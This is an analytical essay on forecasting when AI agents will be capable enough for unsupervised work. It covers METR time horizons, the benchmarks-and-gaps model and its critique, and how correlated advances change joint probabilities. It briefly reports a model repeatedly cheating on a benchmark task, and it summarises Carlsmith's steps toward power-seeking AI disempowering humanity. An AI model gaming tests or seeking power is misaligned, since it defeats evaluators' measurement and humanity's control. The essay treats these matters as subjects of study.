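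Extrapolation has done fairly well against more elaborate arguments, though it has also been too cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, was growing quickly and might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without a large jump.

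Cotra's forecast for 2026, by contrast, stayed close to the trend. Cotra started from a model at about five hours, calculated that the usual rate would lead to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the median to 24 in case progress had sped up. The forecast's 80th percentile was a working week.

### When the tasks become too easy

To measure an agent's horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent completes and tasks it fails. None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to about eight or twenty.

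The choice of curve matters more when data are scarce. METR tested the effect of replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This lowered the 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, because the failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more successes on long tasks. When METR instead left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to a little over seven hours.

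The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single timing of a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to do one.

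METR's assessments of the newest models have therefore become less numerical. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged the advance roughly in line with the trend. In September METR (2026) called the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic.

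The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

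Even so, the growth rate seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a consistent error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense, because an error that doubles every horizon does not change the growth rate. But these checks did not vary the choice of tasks, which is what changed METR's doubling time in January.

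We can be less sure that each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so some of the speed-up since 2023 may come from the scale. Nobody yet knows whether there are similar ranges between a week and a month.

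### What the composite leaves out

A composite measure covers only the enablers its tasks test. METR's tasks test tool use and error recovery, mostly in software. They are self-contained and clearly specified, so they don't require an agent to wait three days for a colleague's reply or work out which of two managers to believe. METR limits how much computing an agent may use, but the horizon doesn't show how much a success costs. The supplier review depends on all of these.

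Other composites have the same weakness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee. An index can rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

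People who extrapolate trends can reply that other kinds of work follow the same path later. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends at different levels. If office work stays behind software by a constant factor, the gap is only a delay. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, as in the November update, even a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half.

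Recent evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the factor isn't constant. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations implied. For September, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Some of that gap may come from the method, because Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting Epoch's index into time horizons, not by testing models on METR's tasks. But if performance on real work is also improving more slowly, a forecaster can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed delay.

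The trend also doesn't show what might end it. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth would level off.

To predict a slowdown, a forecaster has to look at causes. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January revision, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer expand so quickly. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

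The agent could be late even without a slowdown. Software horizons might pass 160 hours in mid-2027 while office agents still accept a supplier's wrong figures when nobody has marked them as wrong. METR's chart would match the forecast, but the company would still have to wait for better error recovery.

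## The case for dating each missing piece

A company waiting for better error recovery wants to know when it will arrive. Some forecasters therefore estimate how many months each missing enabler will take, rather than the chance that it arrives before a deadline.

Estimating durations avoids some of the trouble with multiplying probabilities. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation, a step completed in 2044 counts as a failure, whereas a duration estimate treats it as a longer wait. Minor steps also distort the forecast less. A minor step with a 90% chance still takes a tenth off the product, but one that takes three weeks can delay the result by at most three weeks. The drawback is that forecasters have to estimate how long it will take to do things nobody has done before.

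### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The most detailed attempt of this kind is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It estimates when a "superhuman coder" might arrive. This is a system that can do any coding task in AI research that a leading company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own numbers into the same model, called "benchmarks and gaps".

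The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from METR, such as making code run faster. People who worked on the problems for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI agent of the time scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. They used five of the seven problems, leaving out one that an agent could solve by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031.

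An agent that saturates RE-Bench could still be a poor employee, because solutions to the benchmark's tasks involve only about 500 lines of code and the agent can check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed seven *gaps*, where a gap is the estimated time from one capability milestone to the next, harder one. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones. The table gives medians in months, with 80% ranges in brackets.

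| Gap | What the agent must newly do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long software projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
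| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Overcome whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 74.6 |

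These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, so they pass more quickly if AI research speeds up.

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland guessed that an agent that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours and would need one of about 90 hours. He also guessed that the horizon would be doubling every three months, so closing the gap would take about five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation, which varies all three numbers, gives a median of 18 months.

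The evidence for the other gaps is much thinner. For missing feedback, Lifland started from best-of-K, which means making several attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. Lifland guessed that losing best-of-K would set an agent back by 1 to 18 months, and that this loss makes up 5% to 50% of the difficulty of working without feedback. Lifland also guessed that an agent able to do month-long projects would already have overcome 50% to 90% of that difficulty. Lifland had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine these guesses into an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to Lifland.

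### In sequence or all at once

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, but the longest single gap is about 18 months for both (time horizon for Lifland, missing feedback for FutureSearch). The two forecasts would be almost identical if companies could close every gap at the same time, but they are more than two and a half years apart if companies must close the gaps one after another. The assumption about order therefore matters more than nearly any single estimate in the table.

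Lifland and Jurkovic add up the gaps because each milestone includes the previous one, so an agent can't reach the third before the second. But that order comes from how they defined the milestones, and research doesn't have to follow it. A laboratory can work on handling vague instructions and reducing cost while its agents still fail at month-long projects. By the time the agents pass the first milestone, they may be close to the third.

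Adding the estimates is correct if each one covers only the time remaining after the agent reaches the previous milestone. Estimating durations this way is like using conditional probabilities in the chain rule. Lifland tried to estimate remaining time. The engineering gap came out at six months, and Lifland halved it, reasoning that code size would grow faster if the tasks weren't also getting harder in other ways. The gap for parallel projects is short because an agent that can handle a huge codebase should already have most of the skills. A forecaster who estimates each gap as if starting today and then adds them counts the overlapping work twice.

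The totals of 43 and 75 also have a statistical problem, because adding medians usually doesn't give the median of the total. Suppose two gaps each take 1, 6 or 36 months with equal probability, so each has a median of 6. If both always take the same time, their total is 2, 12 or 72 months, with a median of 12. If they are independent, the nine equally likely totals have a median of 37, because either gap could take 36 months. The example is extreme, but Lifland's ranges are lopsided in the same way.

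The simulation falls between these two cases. It draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7 because Lifland and Jurkovic thought the difficulties were likely to be related. A run in which missing feedback takes unusually long therefore tends to have long gaps elsewhere too. A high correlation keeps the median of the total closer to the sum of the medians, but makes both very short and very long totals more common.

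Neither total is a calendar forecast, because the simulation also has AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median guess was that superhuman coders would make progress on algorithms 8.5 times as fast, and the simulation raises the pace gradually as the gaps close. Lifland's range for RE-Bench saturation centres on late 2026 or early 2027. Another 43 months at the 2024 rate would end in 2030, but the model's median was December 2028. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym reran the code in mid-2025 and found that removing the speed-ups moved the median about four years later.

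### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch's median from the same model was January 2032. Dan Schwarz, who explained the company's reasoning, accepted roughly the same date for RE-Bench as Lifland, and FutureSearch expected a shorter time-horizon gap than Lifland did. FutureSearch and Lifland disagreed about what would come after that gap.

The biggest disagreement was over missing feedback. Developers train agents by rewarding good results, which they identify with automatic tests, human raters or models that imitate human raters. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, teaching it to an AI can hardly take much less, because developers need about that long to produce examples or check the results. The supplier review has a milder version of this problem, since the company learns only at the end of the month whether the work is acceptable.

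The argument is strong if agents have to practise on full-length tasks, but much weaker if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Lifland expected them to, but admitted that fast progress on easily marked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him by changing real work so little.

FutureSearch also thought that changing a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task from making small edits. Developers might have to create artificial examples of good large changes, which could take a long time. Lifland had relied partly on estimates that the price of a given level of performance was falling about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. A thirtyfold reduction takes about ten months at the faster rate and about eighteen at the slower one.

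Schwarz's main candidate for the "other" category was communication between agents. Even a narrow assignment raises questions about which approach to try, which agent does what, and how to combine the results, and thirty agents per engineer would face these questions constantly.

FutureSearch then added almost two years for events outside the model, including government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and trouble at the leading companies, and moved its median to November 2033. Lifland made a similar adjustment, from the end of 2028 to 2030. FutureSearch's gap estimates combine the views of only two professional forecasters, so the difference between 43 and 75 months reflects the judgment of three people.

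### The critic and the coding error

The physicist's main complaint was that the model looked more empirical than it was. The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores had no effect on the simulation, because the forecasters entered their own saturation dates. The curve also relied on assuming that scores would level off at around 2. When the physicist let the data determine the ceiling, it came out at about 0.5, meaning agents had nearly stopped improving. After saturation, the model restarted the time-horizon trend from guessed values, although METR's measurements already provided a starting point. The estimates for the remaining gaps were guesses about technology that did not exist, so nobody could check them.

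Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on *AI 2027*, paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the model might not need RE-Bench, which they had chosen before METR published its time-horizon paper. But they defended the fitted curve, because a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when METR's reference solutions scored 1. They also thought a model should include every important factor, even if they could only estimate it by intuition. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

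Their defence of guesswork is reasonable up to a point. A forecaster who leaves out the missing-feedback gap for lack of data is in effect estimating it at zero months, which is worse than a rough guess. But this only justifies including the gap and doesn't support any particular number for it. Readers who saw a simulation with thousands of runs could easily have thought the numbers had more support than they did.

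Lifland revised the model in May 2025, and its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, eight months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

In December 2025 the authors disclosed an error in the code for AI speed-ups. They meant the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially, but the code applied the exponential to the whole speed multiplier. For example, if research is going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, and superhuman coders will raise this to 8.5, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier halfway through should then be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting this would have moved the median about nine months later.

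The physicist had noticed a sign of the error half a year earlier. Run backwards to 2022, the formula gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. The intended formula can never give a multiplier below 1.

Lifland had also made a mistake about cost and speed. Correcting it raised the estimated gap from 6.9 months to about 8 months using one set of data and about 23 months using another. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between the two corrected figures. Both mistakes made the forecast too early, but their effect was small compared with its original 80% range, which ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

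### What replaced the seven gaps

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's first version, the main question was what time horizon such a system would need and when AI would reach it. Lifland had earlier preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model because it represented the gaps explicitly, while a simpler model had to account for them by requiring a longer horizon. The new model takes the simpler approach, so a forecaster has to account for gaps such as messy instructions and huge codebases in a single number, the required horizon.

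The required 80% horizon is hard to choose. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He estimated a doubling time of four months at that point, so this change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from a median of 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively.

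Their medians for the automated coder moved steadily earlier:

| Forecaster | December 2025 model | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method in August based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

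The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up on average, while a METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and a value of 1.04 gives spring 2030. So this method still requires judgment, though programmers' speed is closer to the outcome being forecast than a score on METR's tasks is.

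Lifland and Kokotajlo could also check their *AI 2027* scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Up to August, events were running behind the scenario, though the authors' forecast timelines were getting shorter.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had investigated Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance.

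All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder than the automated coder because the system must also match the best human teams at choosing research directions and interpreting results. In August, Lifland's median for coding alone was January 2030, so his forecast has moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

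An acceleration of this kind shortens every remaining gap. At a constant 1.7 times the 2024 pace, Lifland's original estimate of 43 months would fall to 25, and FutureSearch's estimate of 75 months would fall to 44. The difference between them would shrink from 32 months to 19.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, notes that METR published the scores behind its estimate of 1.9, and that other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions. The public has much less evidence for AI's 80% share, and therefore for the figure of 1.7. The forecasters' own methods also gave medians more than a year apart, ranging from February 2027 to July 2027 and mid-2028.

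Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have changed their minds too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic has been using more compute for experiments, in which case AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller. Tadepalli also points out that faster AI research is weak evidence of how soon AI will master other kinds of work, where the difficulty may be collecting data. This second objection applies to the supplier review, because Anthropic could automate its own research and still have few examples of what a purchasing manager does when two colleagues disagree about a contract.

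### Two rewrites and one milestone

Unlike these dates for whole systems, the milestone for engineering complexity is specific enough to compare with past events. During 2026, engineers used AI agents to rewrite two very large programs. Jarred Sumner described one of them in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

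Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reported the other in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

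Both projects easily meet the milestone's size conditions of 20,000 changed lines in files totalling 500,000 lines. Both also exceed a month of human work. A person would have to get through more than 3,000 lines an hour to translate Bun in a month of 160 working hours. Both projects went faster than human programmers would have, and GitHub's AI bill was probably much less than a team's pay for a year, although the bill excludes the pay of the people involved.

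The remaining conditions are harder to assess. The milestone requires success 80% of the time, and two published successes don't show how often such projects succeed, because companies seldom write about rewrites they abandoned. It also requires a wide variety of projects from AI research, while both of these were rewrites of existing products. People also supervised both projects, so neither shows what agents could have done alone.

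Even so, the rewrites are evidence that agents don't cross the gaps strictly in sequence. In the model, an agent must complete month-long projects 80% of the time before it moves on to huge codebases. Agents were already handling huge codebases in July, though METR's 50% horizon was still about a week in November. FutureSearch's estimate of eleven extra months for code size now looks too long, at least for rewrites.

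Rewrites are unusually favourable to AI, however, because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both and treat any unintended difference as a mistake. The next milestone doesn't allow this kind of check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only about four times as long. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

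Together these figures imply that the easily checked tasks agents can do are 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary AI company work they can do. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November update, agents would need another 19 to 21 months to handle ordinary work as long as the easily checked tasks they can do now. That is much closer to FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months for missing feedback than to Lifland's six. The comparison is rough, and agents would need longer if horizons on ordinary work grow more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI.

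## What dependence between the advances does to the forecast

Christiano and Sanders might have agreed on separate estimates for algorithms, robots and chips and still disagreed about 2043, because Christiano expected automated research to speed up all three together. Similarly, a forecaster considering the supplier-review agent has to decide whether memory, tool use, error recovery and low cost share causes.

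### Fast and slow worlds

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress is fast through the end of 2027, in which case each of the four enablers has a 90% chance of reaching its threshold by then. If progress is slow, each has a 40% chance. Within each of these worlds the enablers are independent. The overall chance of any one enabler is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The chance of all four is:

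0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴ = 0.40

The 24% that comes from multiplying four separate estimates of 70% misses the fact that the enablers tend to succeed in the same futures.

The chain rule also gives 40% for all four enablers if the forecaster raises each later probability enough to reflect the earlier arrivals. If memory arrives, the chance that progress is fast rises from 60% to 77%, which raises the chance of tool use from 70% to 79%. If tool use also arrives, error recovery has an 84% chance. Once three enablers have arrived, progress is almost certainly fast, and the fourth has an 87% chance. If memory instead misses the deadline, the chance of each other enabler falls from 70% to 50%.

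| Enablers in place by the end of 2027 | Shared pace of progress | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 40% | 24% |
| Three | 24% | 41% |
| Two | 17% | 26% |
| One | 14% | 8% |
| None | 5% | 1% |

If the four advances are independent, the most likely result is that three arrive and one doesn't, which is of little use to a company that wants an unsupervised agent. If the advances tend to speed up or slow down together, that outcome becomes less likely, while complete success and complete failure both become more likely.

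The correlation between any two enablers in this example is only about 0.29, so even modest dependence has a large effect. The result also depends on how different the two worlds are. If each enabler has an 80% chance in the fast world and 55% in the slow one, the chance of all four is 28%. If those chances are 95% and 32.5%, it is 49%. Each enabler has a 70% chance overall in both cases, so a forecaster can't calculate the joint probability just from knowing that the enablers are correlated.

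It can help to count how many separate advances the list contains. If one advance would bring both memory and error recovery, and another would bring both tool use and low cost, only two events are uncertain, and their joint probability is 49%. Grossi makes a similar point about layers of protection against an AI catastrophe in *What are the odds?* (2025). If some layers depend on others, four may amount to only two. Dependence makes a catastrophe more likely in that case, because it happens only if every layer fails.

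### Waiting for the last enabler

Dependence affects dates as well. Suppose each enabler takes three years on average, and its waiting time is exponential, which means that its chance of arriving in the next month is the same however long people have already worked on it. If laboratories pursue all four at once and the waits are independent, the first arrival takes three-quarters of a year on average, because any of the four could be first. With three left, the next takes a year, then a year and a half, and the last takes three years:

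3/4 + 3/3 + 3/2 + 3/1 = 6.25 years

Waiting for the last enabler accounts for almost half of the total expected wait. The expected wait is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 years if researchers can start on each enabler only after finishing the previous one, and 3 years if one cause brings all four at the same moment.

| Assumption | Expected wait | Median wait | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
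|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause brings all four | 3 years | 2.1 years | 63% | 96% |
| Independent, worked on at once | 6.25 years | 5.5 years | 16% | 86% |
| One after another | 12 years | 11 years | 2% | 43% |

The single-cause assumption fits abilities that come from the model itself. For example, an agent may both forget instructions and overlook its own errors because its model reasons poorly over long records, in which case a better model could fix both problems.

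A forecaster can treat the waiting times for advances as independent when different people develop them by different means. For example, harness engineers can build a better memory store while chip makers reduce the price of computing, and neither group has to wait for the other.

Treating the waits as sequential makes sense when one advance supplies what the next one needs. Developers can't collect many examples of agents recovering from mistakes in the third week of a project until agents can keep working that long. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) gives a clearer example from medicine. AI can find promising drugs faster, but researchers still have to recruit, treat and monitor patients in clinical trials, and regulators then have to review the results. Similarly, a company might insist on a three-month trial of the supplier-review agent, which couldn't begin until the agent worked.

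Most lists will combine these cases. Suppose one cause brings memory, tool use and error recovery together after an average of three years, and low cost arrives independently, also after an average of three years. The company then holds its three-month trial. The expected wait is 4.5 years for the technology plus the trial, or 4.75 years. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly added their seven gaps in sequence while allowing their lengths to be correlated.

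Exponential waits are a reasonable model of breakthroughs that could come at any time, but a poor model of steady engineering. If an enabler with an exponential wait hasn't arrived after two years of work, the expected remaining wait is still three years. If each wait is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between two and four years, the expected time to the last of four independent enablers is only 3.6 years. Developing them one after another still takes 12 years on average. Uncertainty about individual dates therefore matters a great deal when the work runs in parallel, because the agent has to wait for whichever enabler is unusually late.

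A shared pace of progress creates weaker dependence than a single cause. Suppose that either every wait averages 1.5 years or every wait averages 4.5 years, with equal probability, and that the waits are independent once the pace is known. The chance that all four enablers arrive within three years rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that they arrive within ten years falls from 86% to 81%. The expected time to the last enabler is still 6.25 years, so a forecaster who reports only the expected date would miss both changes.

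### Why advances arrive together

Shared computing power is the simplest source of positive dependence. A larger training run can improve tool use, memory and error recovery in the same model, and cheaper chips lower the cost of training and running it. A chip shortage or a war could delay all four enablers together.

General training methods have a similar effect. When developers reward an agent for finishing long tasks with software tools, the agent practices both using the tools and recovering when they return an error. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, but this doesn't show that the particular abilities an office agent needs improve together.

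Developers can also create dependence by moving people and money to whatever is holding a system back. Scholars call the sub-system whose poor performance limits the whole system a *reverse salient*, a term the historian Thomas Hughes introduced in 1983, according to Dedehayir (2009) in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*. Tom Standage, quoted in the blog post *Reverse Salients*, gives the example of Thomas Edison's electricity network, which could supply electricity efficiently only within a couple of kilometres of a generator. Other inventors' work on this problem led to distribution by alternating current.

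Mollick applies the idea to AI, arguing that laboratories concentrate on the weaknesses that hold their systems back. Their mathematics improved quickly once it had become an obvious obstacle. Better image generation also let Google's software draw each slide in a deck as a picture, where earlier systems had to write code for it. The models could already summarise a book well, so fixing one weak part made the whole product much better. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) likewise describes developers as increasingly trying to even out AI's abilities.

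In late 2025 Mollick named memory as a weak spot that had barely improved. During 2026, early users said GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens. This is the kind of change Mollick predicted, but a shift of effort may not have caused it, since memory might have improved anyway as models got better.

Moving people to the enablers that are still missing could shorten the wait considerably. In the example of four independent exponential waits, suppose that equal teams work on the four enablers, and that when one team finishes, its members join the remaining teams. If progress on an enabler is proportional to the number of people working on it, each successive enabler takes an average of nine months to arrive, and all four are in place after an average of 3 years instead of 6.25. If people are only half as productive after they move, the expected wait is 3.8 years.

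Real laboratories would gain less if extra people got in one another's way or the remaining problem needed specialists. They also have to know which advance is furthest behind. An agent's poor memory might hide its poor error recovery until developers fix the memory. More effort also hardly shortens some waits. For example, a company can't finish a three-month trial in three weeks by assigning more engineers to it.

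### When one advance delays another

Until a team finishes, however, it competes with the others for a laboratory's limited money, computing power and staff. Sharing staff can therefore create negative dependence while the projects compete, then positive dependence once one succeeds and frees its people to help the others.

Reliability and cost also conflict more directly, because developers can raise reliability by spending more on computation. Consider again the agent that completes one supplier review in five, at $950 an attempt. The company could run several attempts and keep one that succeeds. If the attempts are independent and software can always recognise an acceptable review, eight attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. That meets the threshold of eight projects in ten but costs $7,600, which may be more than a skilled employee's monthly pay.

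Even this estimate is optimistic, because repeated attempts by the same model aren't fully independent. If the agent misreads the currency column the same way every time, the company pays for eight wrong reports.

Suppose a forecaster gives reliable agents a 70% chance and cheap enough agents a 70% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 49%. If agents that are reliable would have only a 60% chance of being cheap enough, the chance of getting both is 42%.

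But this trade-off applies most strongly within one generation of technology. Over several years, reliability and cost may improve together, as better models can make fewer mistakes and cheaper chips can reduce the price of checking their work. Greater reliability makes low cost more likely if it comes from getting more steps right the first time, but less likely if it comes from making dozens of extra attempts to compensate for mistakes.

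### Opinions that move together

Forecasters have looked for evidence of dependence in the reviews of a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities:

- Timelines: people can build AI capable of planning and gaining power by 2070.
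- Incentives: they have strong reasons to build and use it.
- Alignment difficulty: AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use.
- High-impact failures: some systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
- Disempowerment: such systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity.
- Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

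In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and got about 5%. Most reviewers of the report gave their own probability for each step, and Carlsmith published their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. One reader converted these probabilities to log odds, calculated the correlation between each pair of steps, and found more positive correlations than chance would readily explain. The reader put very little trust in this test because the correlations all came from the same few people and so were not independent.

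The pattern is clearest for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Ten reviewers gave a figure for both. All four who gave alignment difficulty at least 70% also gave disempowerment at least 64%. Of the five who gave alignment difficulty 50% or less, four also gave disempowerment 50% or less. A general belief that AI will gain abilities in sudden jumps could explain this, because someone who holds it may think AI is both harder to align and harder to stop.

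The order of averaging and multiplying also affects the total. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six steps. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then averaging the nine results gives about 11%. Averaging the nine probabilities for each step and then multiplying the six averages gives less than 6%.

But these are correlations among different people's opinions about the same future. To find out whether the events themselves tend to occur together, a researcher would need many cases in which each event either happened or didn't.

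Suppose an optimist gives each of the office agent's four enablers a 90% chance, a pessimist gives each 40%, and both are certain that the enablers are independent. Their estimates are correlated across the enablers because the optimist's is higher for every one, even though neither thinks better memory would make tool use more likely.

Their disagreement still matters to a manager who doesn't know which of them to believe. If the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the optimist is right, the calculation is the same as for the fast and slow worlds, and there is a 40% chance that all four enablers will arrive. Averaging the two opinions on each step and then multiplying the averages gives 24%. That would make sense only if who is right about one step, such as memory, had no bearing on who is right about another, such as tool use.

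In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates combined opinions in roughly this way, surveying 42 people about a modified version of Carlsmith's six steps and then creating 5,000 artificial forecasts by choosing a random respondent's answer for each step. Bates admitted that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", because choosing the answers separately removes any connection between them. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean of the forecasts from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates thought a difference of this size was tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

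Good Judgment, a company that recruits people with excellent forecasting records, later put Carlsmith's questions to a group of these "superforecasters". *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median for the whole outcome as 1%, while their medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%. Some of the gap may come from forecasters not raising their probabilities for the later steps enough. But multiplying medians also combines different people's answers, so the gap doesn't measure that mistake alone.

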